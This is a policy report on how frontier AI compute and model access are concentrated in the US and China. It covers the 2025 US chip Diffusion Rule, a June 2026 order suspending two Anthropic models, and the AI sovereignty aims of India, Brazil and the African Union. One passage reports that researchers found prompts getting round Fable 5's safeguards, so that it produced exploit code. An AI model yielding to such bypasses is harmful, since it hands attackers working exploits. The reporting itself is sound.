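# Global South governments and critics on exclusion from the control of frontier AI

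## Who is excluded, and from what

A small number of companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. The United States and China also hold most of the world's compute, the computing power needed to train and run these models, with the United States far ahead. Compute is usually counted in GPUs (graphics processing units), the chips that run most AI models. Governments across Africa, Asia and Latin America object that they depend on a technology they do not control. Some writers go further and describe this as AI colonialism, arguing that AI repeats colonial patterns by taking data, labour and resources from poorer countries while ownership and decisions stay in richer ones. The proposal of coalition control conflicts with both positions, because it would have a group of democracies led by the United States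 hold the lead in advanced AI and set the terms on which others get it.

### The governments concerned

"Global South" is a political label for the mostly poorer and formerly colonised countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific. People disagree about which countries it covers. In *The Differentiated Global South*, Cai and Guan (2026) define it as the countries outside the core of AI's value chain, infrastructure and rule-making. This includes both Fiji and the United Arab Emirates, a rich Gulf state that is trying to attract AI data centres. Cai and Guan, who work at Fudan University in Shanghai, therefore doubt that the South will act as one bloc. They expect loose cooperation on particular matters such as affordable compute or data in local languages. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, use a rival label, "Global Majority".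 They object to exclusion from rule-making as well as from hardware, arguing that Western states and companies dominate the frameworks for governing AI and push other countries' priorities aside.

The Group of 77 (G77) is a bloc of more than 130 developing states that negotiates jointly at the United Nations, often with China. This partnership is awkward on AI because China builds frontier models and most of the bloc only uses them. The African Union, which has 55 member states, ties AI to Agenda 2063, its long-term development plan.

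India and Brazil also belong to the G77, but they are large democracies that are not among the closest US military allies. (Brazil has legally been a "major non-NATO ally" since 2019, but that status carries no promise of defence.) A coalition of democracies has an obvious reason to want them. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) proposed tailored agreements with both governments to bring them "closer into the U.S. orbit".

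### Compute, models and decisions

A country can be short of three different things, and arguments about exclusion often run them together.

A country can lack compute because it has few chips and cannot easily buy more. A foreign government can cause this shortage through export controls, which let it require a licence before a technology goes to foreign countries or foreign nationals. The US Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have capped chip exports to most of the world, but the US government withdrew it that May. Even after the withdrawal, CNAS saw the rule as a clear signal that the United States was willing and able to control who gets compute.

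A country can lack access to the models because a company or a government withholds them. Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate that in September 2025 Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, extended its ban on users in restricted regions such as China to firms anywhere that are majority-owned from those regions. A US order of 12 June 2026 barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, is much harder to withdraw because nobody can recall the copies, but running it still takes compute.

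A country can also have no say in how developers build models, who they release them to, and who may restrict them afterwards.

Yadav (2026), in *Global AI*, places Nigeria with India, Indonesia and Brazil among the largest and fastest-growing user bases for frontier systems. But when Oxford researchers counted the countries where public cloud companies rent out AI chips, South Africa was the only one in Africa. If an American developer or the US government withdraws a model that Nigerians use for work, the Nigerian government has no part in the decision and no domestic substitute of the same quality. TRENDS's *The Compute Hierarchy* describes this as a general pattern in which citizens have AI but their government has no leverage over how developers build it, the terms of its use or whether access is cut off.

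It is also common for countries to host compute they do not control. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) gives the example of a Microsoft data centre in Kenya. The Kenyan state would not automatically control the models inside it, the chips would come from foreign suppliers, and any model running there would fall behind without updates from its provider. Hosting does give a government some power. It can tax the operator, inspect the site, insist on local partners and require that certain data stay in the country. It can also press for technology transfer, meaning the knowledge, equipment and rights needed to make a technology rather than subscribe to it. These powers fall well short of AI sovereignty, which is a state's ability to decide how AI is built, run and governed on its territory without another state or company being able to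 stop it.

In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu turn that distinction into three questions: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and whose chips run in them. The answers can differ sharply. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* covers 775 data centre projects outside the United States, weighted by investment value as a stand-in for computing capacity. US companies operated 48% of the total, which exposes those sites to American law. The paper describes this as an initial estimate from public data. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, find similar mismatches along the whole supply chain. Swiss-headquartered companies occupy nine of the positions they recorded, but production in Switzerland accounts for only one. Vietnamese firms occupy one position, while Vietnam hosts four. Liu and Turobov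 warn that neither a company's headquarters nor its production location establishes government control by itself.

Rich allies of the United States have the same problem, so exclusion is not purely a matter of North and South. In 2026 a committee of the British parliament warned that the country "may not be able to count even on its allies for access to technologies". The University of Oxford (2026) presented that warning alongside its own researchers' finding that Britain does not fully control enough of the compute it hosts. Britain's dependence looks like Brazil's in kind, but the two countries differ in what they can fall back on and in how early anyone would invite them into a coalition.

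### Where the compute and the money are

No government publishes a census of AI chips, so every figure is an estimate, and a large share come from one research group, Epoch AI. Its newest estimate, from October 2026 and listed in its *Geopolitics of AI*, tracks chips through customs records and adds domestic production. By this estimate, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes for itself. The remaining 18% or so is split among all other countries, including Europe, Japan and the Gulf states, so Africa, Latin America and the rest of Asia share less than that.

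Smuggling makes customs records less reliable. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip, used here as the unit of measurement) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's compute. If the customs figure missed all of them, China's share would be closer to 15% than 10%, and the American share would barely change.

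An older method adds up the performance of known computing clusters by location. As of May 2025, it gave the United States about three-quarters of the total and China 15%, according to Epoch AI. This method misses clusters that are kept secret. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses the same data, treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. The two methods err in different ways but give nearly the same American share, which is a fair reason to trust it, though the Chinese share is less certain.

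Ownership of AI chips is even more concentrated than their location, because American companies also own chips abroad. From a dataset of chip purchases by major buyers, Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The dataset covers chips from five makers and misses some owners, so these shares are approximate, but the five American companies hold about as much compute as is located in the entire United States. Manufacturing is more concentrated still. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip.

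The Oxford count measures something simpler, whether a country has any AI compute for rent at all. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 33 countries do, of which 24 have hardware fit for training models and nine only have hardware for running them. (Deloitte quotes the same research as 34 and 24.) Brazil is the only host in South America. The United States has 26 of the 132 hubs, China 22 and the European Union 27. These totals are similar, but the count is a poor measure of power because a hub can be one warehouse or many. It is the best of these measures for showing which countries are excluded, since a country with no hub has nothing to regulate. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, says that governments have come to see compute as a strategic resource partly because it gives them a way to govern AI.

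Counts of all data centres are more common but less useful, because most data centres do ordinary computing. Using a commercial directory, Cai and Guan count 4,438 in the United States, 369 in China and about 260 in all of Africa. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 in the United States.

Investment follows the same pattern. Cai and Guan, citing the Stanford index, put private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. That ratio of 23 to one overstates the American lead, since much Chinese funding comes from the state. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that Beijing has spent more than $150 billion on the AI supply chain since 2014. Yadav puts corporate AI investment worldwide at $581.7 billion in 2025, more than double the year before. Li and Mueller (2026), in *Shared infrastructure can enable sovereign AI*, attribute about 65% of the world total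 to the United States and China together but do not say what kinds of spending they include. The figures from these sources cover spending too different to calculate ratios between them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the biggest US technology companies to spend about $670 billion on data centres alone in 2026, out of almost $1 trillion worldwide.

### The case for coalition control

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out the best-known version in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), under the name "entente". A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, build quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use its lead to gain military superiority, and would offer the benefits of AI to a widening group of countries in return for their support. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues,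 December 2024) similarly urged Washington to work with allies to secure a democratic advantage in frontier AI.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, restated the plan at greater length. Its security argument begins with a forecast that, if progress continues for another year or two, developers will have something like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The paper argues that a state could then put ten million of those minds to work on military strategy and ten million more on weapons, and that a country three years behind would be roughly like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. The case for withholding chips depends heavily on that comparison, which is a prediction about military power. If a three-year lag would be a much smaller disadvantage, the case weakens in proportion.

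The argument is also political. Dictators have always needed people to carry out surveillance and arrests, and those people can refuse. Anthropic contends that powerful AI may remove this dependence and allow automated repression on a far greater scale. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that governments that punish bad news are more likely to hide accidents, as the Soviet Union did at Chernobyl. They also argue that a close race tempts democracies to cut corners on safety, so a comfortable lead makes everyone safer. Someone who accepts all of this about China can still ask why it should limit what Brazil or Kenya may have, and the coalition answers that those countries can join it.

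Under Amodei's terms, coalition members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely among themselves. They would defend one another with AI and against it, coordinate their response to job losses, and align medical approvals so that drugs developed with AI reach patients sooner. Developing countries would benefit from a common approach to deployment. In return, each member would have to help deny adversaries access to the supply chain, adopt compatible rules on biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, reject AI-powered repression, and keep legal safeguards against it at home. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies, admit other countries as they met its standards, and ideally include the whole world in the end.

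Membership would be voluntary, but Amodei also wants staying out to become "less and less attractive", and these aims conflict for a country with no chips of its own. Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells the models in question and lobbies for strict chip controls, though that does not make his argument wrong. Its supporters are also less independent of one another than a list of titles suggests. Amodei thanks Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jason Matheny, who wrote the 2024 Carnegie text with two others, for comments on the 2026 essay. A writer in Current Affairs calls the division into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic", and Tegmark's *The AGI Entente Delusion* argues that the strategy fails even by the standard of US national security.

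A southern democracy's place in the coalition depends on what it can contribute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want India for its electricity, because with India included the coalition generates far more power than China. Their financial model of data centres, which covers ten countries but none in Africa or Latin America, also suggests that India would rise from fifth to second if it built a year faster.

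The offer is weaker on decision-making than on chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues promise those who join a "seat at the AI governance table", but they describe a loose network with no formal structure. Countries with the leading developers would have "the first claim on setting the rules", followed by the countries that host the infrastructure, which would have a substantial say. By that reasoning, a state with neither leading developers nor infrastructure would have little say. Amodei would leave each nation full authority over its own affairs, which protects a member from interference at home but gives it no vote when the US government, or a company in California, restricts a model that its citizens use.

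## Access on American terms: the 2025 chip rule and the 2026 model order

The US government restricted foreigners' access to frontier AI twice within eighteen months, first with the Diffusion Rule on chips and then with the June 2026 order on two Anthropic models. It dropped the rule two days before companies had to comply and lifted the order after 18 days.

### How the chip rule worked

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence for advanced AI chips going to any country, but relaxed that requirement to different degrees for different countries.

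The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, made up the top tier. Companies based there could generally buy unlimited chips without a licence if they certified that they would not pass them on. The bottom tier was about two dozen countries under US arms embargoes, plus Macau, and officials would refuse their licence applications by default. The list in Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) includes China, Russia, Iran and eight African states, such as Sudan, Zimbabwe and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The rule changed very little for the bottom tier. Everyone else, including India, Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria and Kenya, was in the middle tier.

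The bureau set the middle tier's cap in units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is the trillions of operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. From 2025 to the end of 2027, officials would have approved licences by default until the chips licensed for a country totalled 790 million units, and refused any beyond that.

Buyers and governments had several ways around the cap. Any buyer could import up to 26.9 million units a year without a licence, and these did not count towards the national total. A government that gave the United States security assurances could get its country's cap raised by up to 100%. A company based in the middle tier could also apply to become a "national validated end user" if it met American standards for cybersecurity, physical security, staff vetting and supply chains. It would then get its own allowance,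 which grew over time and did not count against the cap. The bureau set these allowances about twelve months behind the computing clusters it expected the most advanced models to need, so even the most trusted Indian or Brazilian company would have stayed roughly a generation behind.

Cloud companies from the top tier had an easier route. With "universal" validated status, they could build data centres across the middle tier without separate licences. They could place no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside the top tier, and no more than 7% in any one country there. American companies had to keep at least half of their total in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirms that these chips did not count against the host country's cap. Under the 7% limit, a cloud company with the equivalent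 of a million H100s could have put 70,000 of them in India, more than India's whole national allocation.

The rule also controlled model weights, a model's trained parameters. Exporting a closed model's weights required a licence if training had used more than 10²⁶ operations, and officials would by default refuse licences for countries outside the top tier. No existing model crossed that threshold, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025). The bureau exempted open-weight models and any closed model weaker than the best open one. American and allied companies could store controlled weights in data centres in middle-tier countries if they met security conditions. The rule also covered models trained abroad on American chips. If an Indian company had trained a closed model above the threshold in India on Nvidia hardware,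 the weights would have come under US export law.

The bureau did not restrict ordinary use of the models, writing that it was imposing "no new restrictions" on access through apps and APIs, the interfaces other software uses to call a model.

### What the cap meant for India

An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,831 units, so the limit of 790 million units is equivalent to roughly 49,900 chips. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the figure at 49,901. The other limits convert in the same way.

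| Route open to India | Limit (millions of units) | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 | about 1,700 |
| National cap, 2025–27 | 790 | about 50,000 |
| National cap with full government assurances | 1,580 | about 100,000 |
| Each validated Indian company, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 | about 100,000 |
| Each validated Indian company, end of 2026 | 4,272.75 | about 270,000 |
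| Each validated Indian company, 2027 | 5,064 | about 320,000 |

Sahu and Rao (2025), in *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000*, compared these limits with what the Indian government was actually building. Its public programme, the IndiaAI Mission, planned between 10,000 and 18,000 GPUs. Even if all of them had been H100s, they would have used between a fifth and just over a third of the national cap. (Some Indian press coverage described the 50,000 as an annual limit, which would have made it three times as generous as it was.)

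Private plans were much larger. Reliance, Mukesh Ambani's conglomerate, had announced a 3-gigawatt data centre campus at Jamnagar. An H100 needs very roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including servers and cooling, so all the chips allowed under India's cap would have drawn about 70 megawatts, a little over 2% of the site's power. A validated company's full allowance for 2027 would have used about 15%. To fill the campus, Reliance would have needed American tenants or a change in the rule.

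CSIS also points out that the cap covered only about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, though the total computing power is the same because each B200 does more than twice the work of the older chips. The main pressure on the cap would have come from demand. Research by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) on US–India technology ties quotes an executive at an American chip company who expected India to exceed the cap soon, as companies bought newer chips to run AI agents and serve models at scale. The executive put the practical limit at roughly 17,000 next-generation GPUs. A chip seller has an interest in forecasting high demand, but Reliance's plans also suggest that demand would be high.

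The rule therefore restricted the ownership of compute in India much more than the amount. Amazon or Microsoft could expand there under a single authorisation valid in most of the world. An Indian competitor had to apply to the US government under stricter conditions, or share an allocation of 50,000 chips with the rest of the country.

### Who objected, and why

The Indian government's response was restrained. Unnamed sources quoted in The Week's *India evaluating impact of proposed US restriction on AI chip export* (2025) said only that they were "evaluating the impact". One official, quoted in Outlook Business's *Will American Curbs on AI Chip Exports Hurt India's AI Mission?*, said the chip rule was "not an immediate crisis" but that India would raise it through iCET, its technology partnership with the United States.

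Indian industry was more worried about large projects. Ashok Chandak, president of the India Electronics and Semiconductor Association, expected little short-term effect but thought uncertainty over licences could hold back large AI installations. According to CIO Insider, he warned that data centres needing several hundred thousand GPUs might be delayed or scaled down, giving global companies an advantage over Indian ones. Another response, published in Digital Terminal, asked for much larger subsidies for Indian chip design, in the hope of an Indian Nvidia within ten years.

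*What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India*, from the Takshashila Institution, the Indian think tank that also published Sahu and Rao, concluded that India could have bought all the chips it wanted for the next few years under the cap. It still called the repeal good for India. Multinationals run large technology centres in the country, and those centres might have had to seek authorisation for chips, or go without once India reached its limit. Companies could avoid that risk by putting new centres in top-tier countries, and investment and engineers would follow, so the cap could have hurt India well before the country reached it. This is a forecast, and the rule did not last long enough to test it.

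CSIS added that, for a country's status, being told it was never going to lead in AI is very different from being told "you are not allowed to try".

India's objections are the best documented. The clearest account of the harm to Brazil comes from an American analyst at CSIS, who expected it to be the worst affected country in Latin America because of a proposed 4.75-gigawatt "AI City" that would cost more than $90 billion and still needed financing. Objections from African governments are harder to find, though that need not mean they approved. Only one African country had public clouds renting out AI chips, so most of these governments had little practical reason to protest against a cap of about 50,000 GPUs.

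Nvidia and Oracle objected far more loudly than any government. Nvidia called the rule "sweeping overreach". Oracle said the rule would hand most of the world's AI and GPU market to Chinese competitors, and CSIS noted that Oracle's own $6.5 billion plan for Malaysia would probably have broken the 7% limit. US officials answered that China could not yet export advanced chips in quantity, and the evidence in early 2025 supported them. The companies wanted to sell more hardware abroad, whereas the Indian think tanks wanted less American control over it. Both groups welcomed the repeal, but it gave only the companies most of what they wanted.

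### Was the rule aimed at the Global South?

The bureau's security case had substance. Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries without restrictions, and later estimates of smuggling suggest the problem was large. The bureau also feared that advanced models would help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons and would support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. Thieves can immediately copy stolen weights anywhere in the world, so the bureau wanted the most capable models and the largest clusters in places it trusted.

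Preventing theft was only one of the rule's aims. The White House (2025) fact sheet said it was essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails", so critics who thought the rule would keep their countries dependent on American technology could point to a publicly stated goal.

No country in Africa, Latin America, South Asia or South-East Asia was in the top tier. Most members of the European Union were also excluded, with 16 of the 27 in the middle tier, including Poland, Portugal and Greece, and Cyprus in the bottom one. Nineteen of NATO's 32 members were outside the top tier, as were Switzerland, Israel and Singapore. The bureau said it had chosen countries whose governments had measures against diversion and whose companies would use AI to advance interests shared with the United States. The rule thus separated a small group of trusted allies from everyone else, including the whole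 Global South.

Some southern states would have gained easier access to chips under the 2025 rule. Since 2023, buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia had needed a licence for any advanced chip, but the rule would have let them make small purchases without one.

### From rationing to promotion

The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal on 13 May 2025. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the bureau told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement. The bureau said the rule would have burdened American companies and "undermined U.S. diplomatic relations with dozens of countries" by giving them second-tier status. The second reason is close to what the Indian critics had said.

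India and Brazil no longer faced a national cap. Earlier controls remained, including those on China and on countries that had needed licences before 2025. The United States issued new guidance as it withdrew the rule, warning companies worldwide that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips without US permission could bring criminal penalties. Those chips are the most obvious alternative for a government hoping to reduce its dependence on Nvidia. Takshashila doubts that the United States can enforce the warning widely.

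Since July 2025, US policy has put more weight on selling American AI abroad. The White House's executive order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* aims to spread American AI, standards and governance models worldwide and to secure "continued technological dominance". According to CyberScoop's *Commerce setting up new AI export regime*, the Commerce Department planned a menu of packages to promote to allies and partners. The Federal Register (2026) notice invited proposals from companies between April and June 2026. IAPS's *Promoting the Stack* explains that the approach appeals to Washington because a country that buys American chips as part of a package may also commit to American models and applications.

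India has sought better terms through trade talks, and Business Today (2026) presented the interim US–India trade deal of February 2026 as protection for India's AI plans. Chips are easier to get than they would have been under the Diffusion Rule, but the US government, which lifted the rule's cap, could still impose another.

### The model order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Amazon researchers then found prompts that got round Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one.

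The government's directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the ban applied both inside the United States and abroad, even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The directive gave no details of the security concern. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department issued it under national security export controls.

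The order's terms did not restrict American users. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the company switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic argued that the order was disproportionate. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities in its tests, and that every model it tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the exploit. If those results are right, the order denied foreign attackers very little that they could not get elsewhere, while taking a general-purpose tool away from everyone else. Anthropic was defending its own product, but it also reports that government researchers tested its safeguards and agreed they were very strong.

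Access returned in stages, starting with US organisations. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of them. It lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. Mythos 5 remained restricted, and Anthropic was still working with the US government on access for its other domestic and international partners. An Indian bank or power company that wanted to use Mythos 5 to find holes in its own systems still had no guarantee of access.

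India raised access to AI models directly with Washington. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at its IT ministry, and a foreign ministry colleague met the US official in charge of Pax Silica, an American initiative on technology supply chains. Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off* reports the assurance in its headline and gives Krishnan's account of American worries about how people might use models such as Mythos. The assurance is useful, but it protects India less than a published rule would, and even the Diffusion Rule lasted only four months.

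### Chips by country, models by nationality

The Diffusion Rule expressly avoided restricting use of the best models over the internet, and the bureau justified its chip limits partly by pointing out that people everywhere could still use them that way. Seventeen months later, the government's June order stopped that use.

The order also ignored the tiers. It treated citizens of close allies such as Britain and Japan as foreign nationals, just like Indians and Kenyans. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, warned companies that under such an order they may be exporting a controlled model if a foreign employee uses it inside the United States, or if their software automatically passes that employee's requests to it. This matters a great deal to India's outsourcing industry. Tata Consultancy Services, for example, has agreed to give Claude to 50,000 of its employees in 56 countries.

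A government can prepare for a chip cap. The Diffusion Rule gave companies 120 days to comply and listed ways to obtain chips beyond the cap, and chips already in the country would have kept working. The June order gave no notice and offered foreign users no licence to apply for. More GPUs in Mumbai would not have helped, because Anthropic holds the model's weights. An Indian company could have switched to Anthropic's older models, a competitor's model or an open-weight one. These would have been enough for many purposes, but not for work that needed the best model available.

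Amodei had supported the chip rule. He and a former Trump security adviser praised its approach in the Wall Street Journal in January 2025. Anthropic objected to the June order mainly on procedural grounds. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent, fair legal process based on technical facts. Such a process would give Anthropic a way to contest the next order, but the company proposed nothing comparable for foreign governments.

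## AI sovereignty: what India, Brazil, the African Union and the G77 ask for

In June 2026 Anthropic switched off two models for every user in India after a single US government order, and the Indian government could do little except ask Washington for assurances. Governments that want a stronger position usually say they want AI sovereignty. The phrase covers several aims with considerably different costs, and speakers often shift from one to another.

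### What AI sovereignty means

In the strict sense, a state has AI sovereignty only if no other state or company can block its decisions about AI on its territory. No country in the Global South has that for frontier models. *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (Belli, 2026) defines it more loosely as a country's capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems, and so to keep self-determination, agency and control over them. Belli draws on a research project at FGV Law School in Rio de Janeiro, which divides the preconditions into eight layers: data, software and models, compute, connectivity, energy, education and research, cybersecurity, and AI safety. Under this definition sovereignty comes in degrees, so Brazil can gain some by training engineers and auditors even if it never makes a chip. Under the strict definition, that training matters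 only if it makes it harder for someone abroad to cut off Brazil's access to AI.

Some scholars whom Belli cites consider full sovereignty an illusion and would aim instead for resilience, the ability to withstand external shocks. A resilient country could import all its AI, as long as losing one supplier did not shut down its hospitals or banks. This goal is more modest and probably more useful for most governments, but it leaves foreigners in control of what the models do and who gets the best ones.

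Sovereignty also differs from self-sufficiency, which would mean producing every layer at home. Belli calls that "a logistical impossibility for most countries", and it is hard to think of an exception, since even the United States depends on a Taiwanese company for its leading chips. Digital Watch's *WS #466 AI at a Crossroads Between Sovereignty and Sustainability* (2025) reports that Ana Valdivia of the Oxford Internet Institute went further at the 2025 Internet Governance Forum, arguing that digital sovereignty is impossible while countries rely on minerals from other nations for their AI chips. By that standard no state is sovereign over anything electronic, so the argument works better against self-sufficiency than against sovereignty.

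Storing data domestically achieves less than its supporters often suggest. A Kenyan hospital could keep every patient record in Nairobi and still lose access to the American model that analyses its scans. Belli notes that private companies tend to frame sovereign AI as infrastructure control and data localisation, both of which cloud companies can sell.

Having several suppliers has a different weakness if they are all in the same country. An Indian bank with contracts at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google is protected if one of them raises its prices or goes bankrupt, but all three are subject to US export controls. To protect itself against those, the bank would need a supplier in another jurisdiction, which near the frontier mostly means China.

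### India: public GPUs and American partners

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with about 10,372 crore rupees over five years, then worth roughly $1.25 billion. By early 2026 the mission offered about 38,000 GPUs, at least twice what it had first planned. The GPUs are of several types, but if all were H100s, they would have used about three-quarters of India's allocation under the Diffusion Rule. Indian analysts who thought the cap left plenty of room were relying on the original, smaller plan.

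Indian cloud companies, not the government, run these chips. Start-ups and researchers rent them for about 65 rupees an hour, less than a dollar, and the government pays part of the price. The chips are therefore in India and under Indian control, though foreign companies designed them. The US government could stop India from adding more, but disabling those already installed would be much harder.

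The mission also funds model development. It allotted 4,096 H100 GPUs to Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru. In February 2026, Sarvam presented language models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, built with Indian languages in mind. Although these are not frontier models, India now has a team that has trained a large model from scratch. That counts toward AI sovereignty under Belli's definition, and it would matter if access to foreign models became less reliable.

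India has combined its public programme with an invitation to American companies. Its 2026 budget gave foreign cloud providers that use Indian data centres a tax holiday until 2047. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) warns that such arrangements, if governments overuse them, can leave the public with a disproportionate share of the risk while companies take much of the return. India also joined Washington's Pax Silica initiative in February 2026. The public programme gives India a fallback, and the partnership makes India less likely to need it. But American companies will own much of the new capacity, so India may gain far more compute without gaining much more control over it.

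The same month, India hosted the AI Impact Summit, which produced the New Delhi Declaration. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives the IT ministry's count of 88 endorsements on 21 February and three later ones from Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that the IT minister described the first 88 as 86 countries and two international organisations. The total is therefore 89 countries and two organisations, though some headlines reported 91 nations.

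The declaration is weak on sharing compute. One of its seven themes is democratising access to AI resources, which it pursues through a voluntary charter on the "democratic diffusion" of AI. Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) also mentions a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools and good practice, and work on skills. None of these measures requires anyone to supply GPUs. The opening lines of a draft sent to EU governments, in Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), speak of AI's benefits being "shared by humanity" but do not address who makes decisions about AI.

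Fortune (2026) reports that both the United States and China endorsed the declaration, and that people who had hoped for a real shift in global AI governance left with mixed feelings. The endorsements are a diplomatic success for India, but they also suggest that the declaration requires little of the countries that hold the compute.

### Brazil: rules first, and a public plan

President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva objects to concentration itself more openly than the Indian government does. Digital Watch's *Digital on Day 1 of UNGA79* records Brazil warning the UN General Assembly in 2024 about "knowledge oligopolies". According to LatestLY (2026), Lula said at the New Delhi summit that a handful of people holding the algorithms and the infrastructure they run on is "domination", not innovation. He also wanted the United Nations to remain the main forum for regulating AI. By June 2026 he had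 linked this to digital sovereignty, which Inversor Latam's *Lula pide la gobernanza multilateral de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026) summarises as countries having the conditions to choose their own technological path.

Lula opened the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, twelve days before an election in which he was running. Brasil de Fato's *Na ONU, Lula critica bets e escala 6×1* (2026) took its headline from his attack on "techno-oligarchs" who want "neoliberalism without rules". In the English text published as *President Lula's full speech at the 81st UN General Assembly* (Lula da Silva and Fox, 2026), he says that Brazil does not fit into anyone's backyard and needs "partners with a positive agenda that promotes development".

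Donald Trump, who spoke next, totally rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and promised to keep the American lead over China "and everyone else", according to *Trump rejeita limitar IA e critica governança global da tecnologia* (Pordeus León, 2026). The US government, which has jurisdiction over most of the world's AI compute, therefore openly rejects Lula's proposal for UN rules.

Brazil backs its speeches with a national AI plan that sets aside about 23 billion reais (roughly $4 billion) for 2024 to 2028 and includes a supercomputer meant to rank among the five most powerful in the world. Business innovation gets by far the largest share, 13.8 billion reais, while about 5.8 billion goes to infrastructure and development and 1.8 billion to public services. Support for regulation, the subject Lula talks about most, gets only about 100 million, but writing and enforcing rules costs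 much less than buying supercomputers.

Regulation can also carry a risk of tariffs. MercoPress' *Lula warns against foreign interference in Brazil's election at the UN Assembly* (2026) reports that some Brazilian goods have faced an additional US duty of 25% since July 2026, with exemptions for coffee, beef and aircraft, among others. The US investigation behind the duty covered Brazil's treatment of digital trade, along with ethanol, deforestation and several other complaints. It is unclear how much of the duty is a response to technology rules, but a smaller economy would have more reason than Brazil to avoid the risk.

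Brazil also wants foreign data centres, which is in tension with the rest of its position. In September 2025 the government offered operators tax relief on equipment if they reserved at least 10% of their capacity for the Brazilian market. Lula presented the policy at the United Nations that month. Martins (2025), in *At UNGA, Lula Defends Democracy and Brazil's Efforts to Regulate Tech*, praised the speech's defence of regulation but thought he was wrong about data centres. The reservation gives Brazilian users a claim on some compute but leaves up to 90% for customers elsewhere, while Brazil supplies the land, water and electricity.

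### The African Union: development before autonomy

African ministers adopted the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in Accra in July 2024. The strategy focuses mainly on whether AI will help with farming, health, schooling, public services and climate adaptation, and says little about ending dependence on foreign suppliers. Its list of infrastructure to build starts with reliable electricity and broadband, followed by data centres and computing power.

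One of the fifteen action areas in the African Union's AI strategy covers both datasets and compute. The Union wants open data, high-performance computing and cloud services that African developers can use, and complains that AI systems are trained mostly on data gathered in developed countries. A separate area covers skills, from schooling to retraining workers whose jobs are at risk, and the Union asks governments to find ways to keep African AI specialists from leaving. Another aims to expand Africa's role in global AI governance. The strategy addresses safety as well as growth, calling for an annual conference on AI safety and security and for African-led research into the risks.

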